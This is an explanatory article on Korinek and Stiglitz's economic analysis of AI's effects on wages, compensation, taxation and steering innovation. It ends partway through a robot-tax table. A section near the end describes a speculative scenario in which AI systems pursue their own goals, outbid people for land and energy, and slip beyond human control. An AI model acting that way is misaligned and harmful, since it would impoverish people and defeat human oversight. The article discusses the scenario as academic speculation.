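# Korinek and Stiglitz on AI, income distribution and steering technological progress

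## What question do Korinek and Stiglitz ask about AI?

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz are economists who have written together since 2017 about how artificial intelligence may change who earns what. Korinek teaches at the University of Virginia and works mainly on the economics of AI. Stiglitz, at Columbia University, shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which some people know more than others, and has written about inequality for decades. In March 2026 he still expected AI to worsen both economic and political inequality, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*.

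Most economists, including Korinek and Stiglitz, would agree that a technology that lets a country produce more could, in principle, make everyone in it richer. But Korinek and Stiglitz think economists have to do more than make this claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), they write that "we also have to say how we can make this happen."

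AI can raise output while lowering wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 65 as wages and the owners of machines, land and companies receive 35. AI then raises output to 110 but lowers wages to 60, leaving the owners with 50. If the owners gave workers 8 units, workers would have 68 and owners 42, so both would have more than before. But market forces don't make the owners do this. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore ask how everyone can still gain when AI raises output and lowers wages, and what a government should do if it cannot arrange such a transfer, or can do so only by wasting much of the gain.

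### The papers and their versions

Korinek and Stiglitz began with income distribution. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American body that circulates economists' working papers, issued their paper on the subject in December 2017, and it became a chapter of the book *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. In it, they work out under what conditions the winners from AI could compensate the losers.

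*Steering Technological Progress* asks whether, when compensation fails, policy should change which machines people invent. In an April 2020 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) started from the premise that an economy should offer well-paying jobs to all able-bodied workers, either because jobs give life meaning or because large permanent transfers are politically hard to sustain. Their August 2020 draft contains the core model, but its sections on economies that produce several goods are unfinished. Their August 2021 draft keeps the premise and the core model. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a research foundation that had helped fund the work, published a version in May 2025, and the NBER published another in March 2026. In the NBER version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) also examine the limits of steering: as technology devalues labor, steering at first becomes more worthwhile,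 but past a threshold its benefits decline and policy has to rely more on redistribution.

Two papers apply the argument to poorer countries. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could reverse what those countries have gained from joining the world economy. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, set out domestic policies and changes to global governance in response.

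### The vocabulary

A *factor* is an input to production that earns an income, such as labor, capital or land. Labor earns wages and land earns rent. An innovation usually changes how much of each factor employers want, and therefore how much each one earns.

In 1932, the British economist John Hicks classified innovations by their effect on the demand for labor at a given wage. A *labor-saving* innovation lowers that demand, and a *labor-using* innovation raises it. In the policy memo *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek uses a simpler test of whether wages fall or rise. The two tests agree as long as wages are free to adjust. Korinek also distinguishes this absolute effect on labor from its gains relative to capital. Progress is *capital-biased* if capital gains proportionately more than labor, even when both gain.

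*Worker-replacing* technology is the extreme case of labor-saving technology, in which a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. An employer will not pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages fall as the price of machines falls.

Most technology falls well short of that. Economists measure how far short with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which employers raise the ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. At an elasticity of 0.6, employers raise the ratio by 0.6%. Capital and labor are called gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1.

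In the example above, the handover of 8 units turns the arrival of AI into a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person or group better off and none worse off. Ideally, the handover would be a *lump-sum transfer*, a payment or tax that does not depend on anything people do, so nobody works or invests less to avoid the tax. Real taxes fall on wages, profits or spending, and people change their behavior in response. When the ideal policy is unavailable, economists look for the *second-best* policy, the best one among those available. A policy that would be pointless in an ideal world can be sensible in a second-best one. Korinek and Stiglitz use this reasoning to defend *steering*, the use of taxes, subsidies, research funding, rules or persuasion to change which innovations people make.

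### Why a more productive worker may gain little

People who build AI often promise that it will augment workers rather than replace them, but AI can augment workers without being good for them. This distinction matters for everything Korinek and Stiglitz say about steering technological progress.

A *labor-augmenting* innovation lets one worker do the work of more than one. (The 2017 paper uses this term for what the later papers call labor-using.) Such an innovation raises the wage by giving each worker more work to sell. But it also lowers the price of each unit of work, because every other worker has more to sell too, while the stock of machines and buildings stays the same.

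The August 2020 draft has the algebra needed to see which effect wins. Output *y* comes from one unit of capital and one unit of labor, multiplied by the productivity terms *a*ₖ and *a*ₗ:

*y* = (*a*ₖ^ρ + *a*ₗ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), and the competitive wage is *a*ₗ^ρ × *y*^(1−ρ). Now raise *a*ₗ by 1%. Output goes up by labor's share of income, which is 1 minus the capital share. Put that into the wage formula and the wage changes, in percent, by ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − capital share), which simplifies to:

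**wage change = 1 − (capital share ÷ elasticity of substitution)**

The same steps give the change in the return to capital, which is labor's share divided by the elasticity. A 1% labor-augmenting gain has the following effects when the capital share is 0.35.

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in wage | Change in return to capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.17% | +2.17% |
| 0.6 | +0.42% | +1.08% |
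| 1.0 | +0.65% | +0.65% |
| 1.5 | +0.77% | +0.43% |

At an elasticity of 0.6, when workers become 1% more productive, their pay rises by about 0.4% and the owners of capital gain about 1.1%. In Korinek's terms, this innovation is both labor-using and capital-biased. At an elasticity of 0.3, higher productivity lowers workers' pay.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe the threshold a little too pessimistically. They write that returns to labor fall when the elasticity is below 1, but by their own wage formula, pay per worker falls only when the elasticity is below the capital share, here 0.35. Between 0.35 and 1, pay rises while labor's share of income shrinks. The calculation also holds the stock of capital fixed. If the higher return attracts investment until it falls back to its original level, the wage eventually rises by the full 1%.

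Ride-hailing shows how hard it is to classify a real innovation. In the August 2020 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz treat the platforms as labor-augmenting, since drivers spend less time looking for passengers, but suggest that drivers' returns fell anyway. In the policy memo, Korinek lists Uber and Lyft as examples of labor-using innovation because they raise the overall demand for labor. Both descriptions may be fair, since an app that finds passengers and gives directions lets people drive who could not have done so before, but also makes knowing the city much less valuable. The effect of a technology therefore depends on which workers one considers.

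### The premise that AI replaces labor

In 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz accepted that most AI would help at least some workers, above all the people who apply it. Some technologists preferred the term "intelligence assisting" innovation for this reason. But Korinek and Stiglitz thought that, across the whole economy, AI was more likely to substitute for labor than to assist it. Their main reason was that an AI close to general human intelligence might leave no large areas of work that only people could do. Earlier automation had left such areas, even after machines took over much physical labor and computers took over much routine data processing.

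Korinek's historical evidence for a labor-saving trend is weaker than this argument. In an essay for INET, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek points out that American output per person has roughly doubled since 1980 while the median real wage has grown by barely 10%. Because the median wage still rose, on Korinek's definitions these figures show only that the typical worker gained less than others did. Korinek also concedes in the memo that globalization and institutional change played a part. A fall in real wages would be better evidence, but Korinek writes in the memo that the pay of non-supervisory workers declined and in the essay that it stagnated. Korinek also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who studied industrial robots and did find lasting losses of both jobs and wages in manufacturing communities. However, most AI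 is very different from factory robots.

In the August 2020 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz reject the view that blind technological and market forces fix the course of invention. They attribute that course to human decisions about what, where and how to innovate. For example, navigation systems and driverless cars both draw on AI, but a navigation system lets someone with little knowledge of an area work as a driver, while a driverless car may remove the need for a driver. The premise is consistent with their rejection of fatalism if it is read as a forecast of what inventors will produce when nobody steers them.

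Two predictions that they cited in support are now out of date. One was Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, which the steering drafts say could happen over "the next decade or two." The estimate covers jobs that machines might become able to do, so it is a poor guide to how many people will lose work. Current forecasts of displacement are much lower. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans (roughly 7% of those employed) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

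The other prediction was a median expert estimate that human-level AI would arrive around 2040 to 2050. Expectations have moved the opposite way here, and by late 2026 many of the people building the most capable systems expected it within a few years. The two revisions are hard to reconcile, because a machine that could do whatever a person can do would presumably disrupt the jobs of far more than 7% of workers. Anyone who accepts both must believe either that adoption will be slow or that people will keep finding work that machines don't do.

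### What the labor market shows so far

In his memo, Korinek names the level of wages, rather than the number of jobs, as the main thing to watch, but much of the recent American evidence is about jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers count 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers reduced white-collar jobs mostly by not hiring, rather than by laying people off.

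The size of that gap depends heavily on the choice of trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, instead extends the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and gets a shortfall twice as large for finance, information, and professional and business services.

Output in these sectors has kept growing while employment has shrunk, as one would expect from a labor-saving technology. But the decline began before employers could have reorganized around ChatGPT. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers cite higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes.

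Their figures on entry-level jobs are more informative because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. It barely moved across the broader economy. Interest rates alone do not obviously explain that difference, although the industries that took up AI fastest may also have overhired most in 2021.

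The best evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use to administrative records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in earnings and hours between workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not. Most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted the tools, and workers reported that they helped, but earnings and hours did not change. In a summary of the same research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they rule out effects larger than 2% after two years, and the result holds for early-career jobs and for workplaces that invested heavily. If chatbots had caused firms to stop hiring, total hours at those workplaces should have dropped.

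This test is better designed than measuring a gap from a trend line, and it is evidence against the premise for the first two years of chatbots. It is much weaker evidence about what comes later. Employers in the study were reorganizing tasks and adding duties such as overseeing AI output well before any effect appeared in pay. Korinek and Stiglitz allowed for such a delay in 2017, noting that computers spread through offices in the 1980s but raised measured productivity only in the 1990s. A chatbot that speeds up part of a job is also very different from the worker-replacing machine in their model. The Danish records cannot show what happens to wages once employers can buy a machine that does the whole job.

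## When could the winners from AI compensate the losers?

In their 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz ask what happens to workers once employers can buy a machine that does a whole job, and whether the people who gain could compensate the workers who lose. They use a *utility possibilities frontier*, a curve showing the highest well-being one group can reach for each level of another group's well-being.

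In the earlier example, workers receive 65 units and owners 35 before AI. For simplicity, we use income as the measure of well-being. If transfers cost nothing, the frontier before AI contains every way of dividing 100 units between the two groups, and AI moves it outward to every way of dividing 110. Without a transfer, workers get 60 and owners get 50, which is one point on the new frontier. Both groups would be better off than before AI under any division that gives workers more than 65 and owners more than 35. Korinek and Stiglitz consider five settings, which differ in how well markets work and what transfers cost.

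### Compensation as missing insurance

Korinek and Stiglitz start from an ideal world in which people can insure themselves against anything before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Since nobody would want to risk losing out from AI, people would sign contracts under which the eventual winners pay the eventual losers, and everyone would share in the gains.

Workers cannot buy this insurance in any real market. They would have had to buy it before anyone thought AI likely, perhaps generations ago, because a policy bought today would be very expensive. It is also hard to write a contract about a technology that nobody has invented. Innovators would be the natural sellers, but they know more than workers about what is coming, and they would have little reason to innovate if they had promised away all the gains.

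Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a government that taxes the winners to pay the losers is providing compensation that a complete market would have supplied. This makes the economy more efficient when judged before the innovation, when people don't yet know whether they will win or lose. People who call it interference with the market are judging it afterward, when everyone knows which side they are on.

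The insurance argument is a good reply to someone who opposes compensation on free-market grounds, but it supports far more redistribution than AI alone would call for. People who did not know their place in the economy would also insure against being born poor. An opponent can also answer that nobody actually agreed to such an insurance contract.

Shares in AI companies are probably the closest thing to this insurance that anyone can buy. In *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood suggest that governments could hold such shares in a public fund, or make sure that citizens own them, since the shares would pay most when AI had eroded wages and the taxes on wages. However, share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect, so a government that buys now pays full price for those profits, though it still protects its citizens against surprises.

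### What transfers cost

If transfers are free and markets otherwise work well, compensation is always possible. In the example, workers could end up with anything from 65 to 75 units. Korinek and Stiglitz regard resistance as rational when workers are not compensated, and they include the resistance of the Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Workers might still resist if offered 65.1 units. In experiments where one person proposes a split of a sum and another can veto it, people often prefer nothing to a share they find unfair.

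In practice, some money is lost when it is transferred. In the example, workers need 5 units and owners have gained 15, so compensation is possible only if at least a third of what owners pay reaches workers. If less reaches them, AI cannot be a Pareto improvement, and Korinek and Stiglitz would hesitate to call it an "innovation" because it makes some people richer and others poorer.

Some economists think that in actual economies the winners could not fully compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz are more hopeful, because a government can also change patent law, competition policy, minimum wages and education, all of which affect who earns what. But they admit that they cannot rule out that compensation is impossible. They are also wary of the claim that the gains will eventually trickle down. Workers did eventually gain from the Industrial Revolution, partly because innovators had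 an interest in publicly funded education, an interest that the owners of sufficiently smart machines would not share.

If every individual counts, hardly any innovation is a Pareto improvement, because a successful entrepreneur usually hurts a competitor. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore apply the Pareto test to groups large enough to matter politically or economically. This is reasonable, but it hides losses within the groups. AI may lower the pay of radiologists while raising that of computer scientists, and a payment that compensates workers on average would not fully cover the radiologists' losses.

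### When everyone can lose

In an economy whose markets work badly, a better technology can make compensation impossible even if transfers are free. Korinek and Stiglitz illustrate this with the Great Depression, drawing on work by Stiglitz, Domenico Delli Gatti and others. Farming had improved so quickly that food prices and farm incomes collapsed. Farmers needed to move to the cities, but moving took money, their farms had lost value and they could not borrow. They became too poor to buy what city workers made, so city workers lost as well. On this account, government spending during the Second World War ended the trap by raising demand, moving people to the cities and retraining them.

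Most histories of the Depression give a larger role to bank failures and monetary policy. Korinek and Stiglitz offer their account only as one interpretation, and they do not insist that AI will work the same way. The example still shows how much may depend on whether people displaced by AI can afford to move and retrain.

In the remaining setting, people choose which innovations to make. Innovators seek private profit, and some of that profit is taken from other businesses rather than earned from new output. Korinek and Stiglitz cite high-frequency trading, in which firms spend heavily to trade a fraction of a second sooner than their rivals. Such a race could leave everyone worse off, which gives the government a reason to influence innovation directly.

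In 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz claimed that this could happen even if markets worked perfectly once the innovation existed. They dropped that clause from the version in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). The clause was hard to reconcile with their claim that progress can always benefit everyone when markets work and transfers are free. In both versions, they expect few AI innovations to be like this.

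### What a worker-replacing machine does to wages

Innovation creates inequality in two ways. First, innovators can earn *rents*, meaning income beyond what their innovation cost them. This happens if few people have the necessary skills, or if the first firm in a market can undercut anyone who follows. Second, innovation changes wages, land rents and returns to capital, which affects people who had nothing to do with the innovation. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*.

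The second channel can hurt workers even if innovators earn no rents at all, and Korinek and Stiglitz isolate it in a small model. People supply an amount *H* of labor, and machines supply a further amount *M*. Output *Y* depends on this total and on the stock of capital, *K*:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

Because *H* and *M* are simply added together, the machines are worker-replacing. Competition sets the wage at *F*ₗ, the output that one more unit of labor adds, and the return on capital at *F*ₖ, the output that one more unit of capital adds. If doubling both inputs doubles output, these payments use up everything the economy produces:

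(*H* + *M*)*F*ₗ + *KF*ₖ = *Y*

Now add a little more machine labor. Output rises by *F*ₗ for each unit, and all of that goes to the owner of the new machine. The total paid to the labor and capital that were already there therefore cannot change:

(*H* + *M*)*F*ₗₗ + *KF*ₖₗ = 0

Here *F*ₗₗ is the change in the wage and *F*ₖₗ the change in the return on capital when labor increases by one unit. The first term is negative because extra labor lowers the wage. The second is positive because capital is now scarcer relative to labor, and capital gains the amount that existing labor loses.

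If the two cancel, the surplus for compensation has to come from machines that produce more than they cost. Suppose that output is *Y* = *K*^(1/3) × (*H* + *M*)^(2/3), where *K* is capital, *H* is human labor and *M* is machine labor, with one unit each of capital and human labor. Before machines, output is 1, of which workers receive 0.667 and capital owners 0.333. A machine that can do one worker's job then becomes available for 0.5. Employers buy machines until total labor has risen to 2.37 and the wage has fallen to 0.5. Output is now 1.778, and 1.093 is left after paying 0.685 for the machines.

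| Cost of a machine | Wage | Capital income | Output net of machine costs | Most that a transfer could waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 | – |
| 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.351 | 1.001 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.593 | 1.093 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 2.370 | 2.620 | 80% |

At a machine cost of 0.5, workers lose 0.167 and capital owners gain 0.259. The owners could fully compensate the workers and still be 0.093 better off, but nothing in the market makes them do it.

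Compensation is hardest when machines are only slightly cheaper than people. At a machine cost of 0.65, workers lose 2.5% of their pay while the economy gains almost nothing, so a transfer that wasted even 5% of the money could not leave everyone at least as well off as before. As machines get cheaper, wages fall further, but compensation becomes much easier to afford.

The economist Tyler Cowen discussed the paper at the 2017 conference behind the book and wrote the chapter that follows it, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He points out that automation also makes goods cheaper, so people who lose pay get something back as consumers. The model already accounts for this because it measures wages in goods, and a wage of 0.5 buys less than a wage of 0.667. But the model has only one good, and workers would do better than it implies if AI lowered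 the prices of the things they buy more than other prices. Cowen thinks poorer buyers are more likely to get cheap goods if progress comes mainly from software, since extra copies cost almost nothing, than if it depends on expensive hardware.

### Which gains a government can tax without shrinking the economy

In the example, the owners of existing capital gained 0.259 without doing anything. They built their factories before the machines arrived, so a tax on the windfall cannot change how many they built. Korinek and Stiglitz infer that, at least in principle, a government can compensate workers without discouraging production.

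A one-off tax on existing capital works only if the government can tell old capital from new, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge, and only if investors did not expect the tax. Korinek and Lockwood are more pessimistic about it. A government that has imposed the tax once has the same reason to do so again, and investors who foresee this will invest less. Owners may also regard the tax as expropriation.

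Korinek and Lockwood prefer a tax on consumption. People pay it when they spend, whether the money came from wages or from a factory built long ago, so the government does not have to distinguish old capital from new. A 50% consumption tax takes a third of the money people have available to spend. A constant rate does not penalize saving, but they concede that an unexpected increase would be a hidden tax on existing wealth.

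A tax on all capital income may also do less harm than the theory suggests. In the example, a 28% tax would raise the 0.167 needed to compensate workers and leave owners with 0.426 per unit of capital, up from 0.333 before the machines. The tax would discourage some new investment, but investors would still have more incentive to invest than they had before AI.

That calculation describes a single closed economy. In reality, owners could put new data centers in a country with lower taxes, or report their profits there. The taxing country would then lose the revenue and some of the production.

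Owners cannot move land, and land matters more over time. Because capital earns a high return, owners build more of it, and employers buy more machines to go with it. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if capital keeps pace with machine labor, wages may not fall, although labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. In the numerical example, however, extra capital only brings in extra machines, so the wage stays at 0.5 and does not return to 0.667.

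Eventually growth is limited by something in fixed supply, most obviously land. Wages then fall and landowners collect the gains. Even if wages held steady, higher housing costs could leave workers worse off, for example by pushing them to the edge of the city and into longer commutes. But landowners cannot respond to a tax by supplying less land, so if *K* in the example stood for land, a 28% tax on its rents would compensate workers permanently without reducing output.

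Cowen also expects energy, and possibly land, to limit production, and suggests giving everyone some land or a stake in a public fund. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and some datasets to the list of fixed factors. They warn that a government can mistakenly treat a factor as fixed when its supply can grow, since companies will look for new deposits if doing so is profitable. Monopoly profits are a good target for taxation for the same reason as land, but a large profit may only be the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

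Governments will probably need these sources, because most advanced economies rely heavily on taxing labor. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is half of output when capital's share is one third, but less than a tenth when that share is 90%.

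### Whether the winners would pay

Korinek and Stiglitz leave the politics of redistribution out of their analysis, although they suspect it may be the harder problem. They do observe that in a democracy where workers have most of the votes, innovators as a group would be wise to share their gains. But each innovator does better by avoiding taxes and lobbying for exemptions.

Cowen doubts that democracy could survive the redistribution of nearly everything a country produces. The closest existing cases are Brunei and Qatar, where citizens receive a lot of money from the government and foreigners do much of the work. Whoever controls the oil can buy off potential opponents, and neither monarchy seems to be moving toward democracy. Cowen adds that corruption might make redistribution on this scale impractical. Two small monarchies are weak evidence about what would happen to an established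 democracy, but workers in any country would have less power if nobody needed their labor, because striking would no longer put pressure on anyone.

The economist Matthew Weinzierl is more optimistic about taxing the winners. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he notes that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, regardless of what theorists advise. One reason may be that such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which would matter more if AI made a few owners extremely rich.

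### Patents and a capital tax

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider what a government could do if it could not make lump-sum transfers. In their model, a longer patent life encourages innovators to produce more machines, which lowers the wage *w*. The government taxes capital at a rate τ and gives the proceeds to workers, whose income is *w* + τ*K*(τ). A higher rate brings in more from each unit of capital, but owners supply less of it. If they do not cut back too much, the government can allow some patent protection and use the tax to make up for the lower wage.

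A second version adds growth. Workers' income over time, discounted to the present, is roughly:

(1 − *i*) × (1 − (1 − τ)*b*) ÷ (*r* − *g*)

Here *i* is the share of output that goes into investment, *b* is the share of the rest that innovators capture, τ is now a tax on innovators, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is growth. Longer patents raise both *b* and *g*. With a discount rate of 5%, raising growth from 1% to 2% increases the present value of workers' income by a third if their starting income stays the same. Workers therefore gain if the longer patents and extra investment reduce their current income by less than a quarter. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the best patent life for workers usually allows some innovation.

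Korinek and Stiglitz's condition for this seems to be backwards. They require that growth not respond too strongly to patent life, relative to the innovators' share, but a strong response makes longer patents worthwhile. A bigger limitation is that their formula gives workers everything left after the innovators' share and investment. It has no separate capital owners or landowners, so the wage losses in the machine model cannot occur. Patent law also has little effect on firms that keep their methods secret, or whose customers stay because everyone else uses the same service.

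### When people lose jobs as well as pay

The analysis so far assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, though at a lower wage. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why AI might cause unemployment instead. First, employers may not want to cut wages, because workers who see owners getting richer may consider a pay cut unfair and put in less effort, possibly wiping out the gain from the technology. At the extreme, the market wage could fall below what people need to stay healthy enough to work. Second, machines may replace workers faster than those workers can retrain or find new employers, even if there are enough jobs in the long run.

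Korinek and Stiglitz think the government should subsidize jobs rather than simply hand out money if people value work for its meaning as well as its pay, although they note that most retired people seem to manage without jobs. Weinzierl also favors payments that encourage work. Korinek and Lockwood cite a stricter test from Korinek's work with Megan Juelfs, under which a government should tie payments to work only if work benefits other people or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. Cowen adds that a job the government has obviously invented may carry little status.

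### If AI outbids people for land and energy

The 2017 paper ends with a speculative scenario in which AI systems far more capable than people own property and pursue their own goals. At first, people benefit from trading with them. As the systems multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy until many people can no longer afford to raise children, and the human population shrinks. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote in 2017 that AI would likely push ordinary people below subsistence, but in the 2019 version they describe this only as a risk.

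Because fixed factors such as land are so important, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest limits on selling them to AI, which would create a kind of human "reservation." People start out owning these scarce resources and could keep using them whatever the price, provided they never sold. But they would be tempted to sell, because AI systems could use the resources more profitably and might be more patient. The limits would protect only people who own something to begin with. For energy, which people use up, Korinek and Stiglitz propose permanent usage rights or an income that rises with prices.

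Korinek and Lockwood propose a tax instead. They imagine an AI system that owns all the capital, while people live off the tax revenue. A higher tax gives people more today but leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or around 4%. It rises to about 11% if capital is very productive and people are less willing to wait to consume.

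Weinzierl asks why an AI system beyond human control would allow anyone to tax it. The same question applies to the reservation, and Korinek and Stiglitz concede in a footnote that their proposals assume AI would respect human property rights.

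## When is steering innovation better than redistributing its gains?

A government can compensate the losers from AI only if it can take money from the winners and get most of it to the losers. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz start by assuming that the government cannot redistribute any money but can influence which technologies people invent and use. This assumption isolates what steering can achieve by itself. They accept that most real governments can redistribute to some extent, but not perfectly.

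In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, people own different amounts of labor, capital and other factors. The technology determines how much the economy produces and what each factor earns. Competing firms choose the technology that gives the most output from the available factors, which economists call *production efficiency*. A government that could make costless transfers would choose the same technology and then share out the proceeds. Without transfers, people have only what their factors earn, so the government may prefer a technology that produces less but pays poorer people more.

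It can lead firms to that choice by taxing the technology at the rate

τ = −*F*ₗₐ × Cov(*u*′(*c*), ℓ)

Here *F*ₗₐ is how much a little more of the technology raises the pay of a factor, and *u*′(*c*) is the well-being a person gains from one more unit of consumption, which is larger for poorer people. The covariance is positive if people who own more of the factor, ℓ, tend to need money more. This is usually true of labor, so the tax is negative (a subsidy) for a technology that raises wages and positive for one that lowers them. If a technology affects several factors, the tax is the sum of their terms. The government returns the revenue to whoever paid it, so the tax changes only which technology firms choose.

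The rule sometimes favors better machines over more productive workers. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, making capital more productive raises wages relative to the return on capital. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of doctors, who both diagnose and advise: a machine that diagnoses more efficiently may raise what they earn from giving advice. The May 2025 version of the paper extends the rule to several goods, so it also favors innovations that lower the prices of things poorer people buy.

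In this model, firms choose a Pareto-efficient technology without government intervention, so steering always makes someone worse off. The government has to decide how much one group's gain is worth relative to another group's loss.

### What it costs to automate fewer tasks

In their August 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz apply the model to automation. Machines do a share *A* of all tasks and people do the rest. Output is

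*F* = (*K*/*A*)^*A* × (*L*/(1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*)

Capital owners receive a share *A* of output, and workers receive 1 − *A*. Suppose the economy has 0.4 units of capital and 0.6 units of labor. Output is highest, at 1, when machines do 40% of the tasks, and workers then receive 0.6. If the government cuts automation to 30% of tasks, output falls by about 2%, but workers' income rises to 0.685.

If no money were lost in the transfer, redistribution could give workers the same income as steering innovation would and leave owners with more. The difference between the two policies is smaller if a fifth of what owners pay never reaches workers.

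| Policy | Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Steering | 30% | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.294 |
| Free transfer | 40% | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.315 |
| Transfer that wastes a fifth | 40% | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.294 |
| Steering plus that transfer | 35% | 0.995 | 0.685 | 0.300 |

Combining steering with transfers works better than either policy alone because the first bit of steering wastes almost nothing. When automation falls from 40% to 39% of tasks, workers gain 98% of what owners lose. As automation approaches 30%, workers gain only 61% of what owners lose from each further cut. If transfers waste a fifth of the money taken from owners, the government should therefore steer automation down to about 35%, where further steering would waste a fifth too, and use transfers for the rest of the redistribution.

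In the May 2025 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz derive the general condition that the government should steer innovation until the output lost to a little more steering equals the transfer costs it saves. If transfers cost nothing, the government should maximize output and redistribute the gains. It should steer more as transfers become more costly.

A government that cared only about workers and could not make transfers would still allow some automation. In this example, it would automate about 17% of tasks, which gives workers 0.733. With less automation, workers would get a larger share of a much smaller output and end up with less.

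Political resistance to transfers is a weaker reason for steering than their cost. Owners lose 0.106 if the government steers to 30%, but 0.085 if it gives workers the same income through a costless transfer. Owners powerful enough to block the transfer would have even more reason to block the steering. The political argument is stronger if the resistance comes from voters who dislike paying people not to work, or if owners don't notice what steering costs them.

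### Why steering matters more at first and then less

In the 2025 and 2026 versions, Korinek and Stiglitz consider what happens as technology makes labor less valuable. Transfers have to grow to make up for lower wages, and the higher taxes needed to fund them waste more for each extra dollar raised. This makes steering more attractive. But steering helps workers by raising their wages, and a given percentage increase in a very low wage adds very little income.

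Suppose steering can raise wages by 10%. If workers earn 60 units and each additional unit delivered by transfer costs 0.1 units, steering adds 6 units to their pay and saves the 0.6 units it would cost to transfer that amount. If wages have fallen to 40 and the cost per unit transferred has risen to 0.25, steering saves 1 unit. If wages have fallen to 6 and the cost per unit is 0.4, it saves only 0.24.

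The first effect also appears in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which models an economy where AI raises the wages of some workers and lowers those of others. To fully compensate the workers who lose, the government has to tax a growing share of the winners' wages as AI spreads.

Past some threshold the second effect dominates, and Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that policy should shift toward redistribution. The threshold is a theoretical result, and nobody appears to have estimated where it lies. An estimate would require knowing how fast the cost of transfers rises with their size and how much policy can change wages by influencing innovation. Both are hard to measure, especially in an economy where labor has lost most of its value.

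*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) describes a different threshold. If AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers so far that they would rather do manual jobs, the optimal policy is to tax AI capital and subsidize manual labor and traditional capital. Better AI therefore strengthens the case for a tax at this threshold, but weakens the case for steering at Korinek and Stiglitz's. A government would need to know which problem it faced before deciding how policy should respond to better AI.

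### A tax on machines

Korinek and Stiglitz also study a robot tax in an economy like the machine-labor example, where the wage is 0.667 without machines. If the government cares only about workers and gives them all the tax revenue, each worker receives a wage equal to the price of a machine, including the tax, plus a share of the revenue.

| Machine cost | Tax | Wage | Tax revenue | Workers' income | Owners' income |
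|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.500 | – | 0.500 | 0.593 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | none | 0.200 | – | 0.200 | 3.704 |
| 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.997 | 1.297 | 1.646 |

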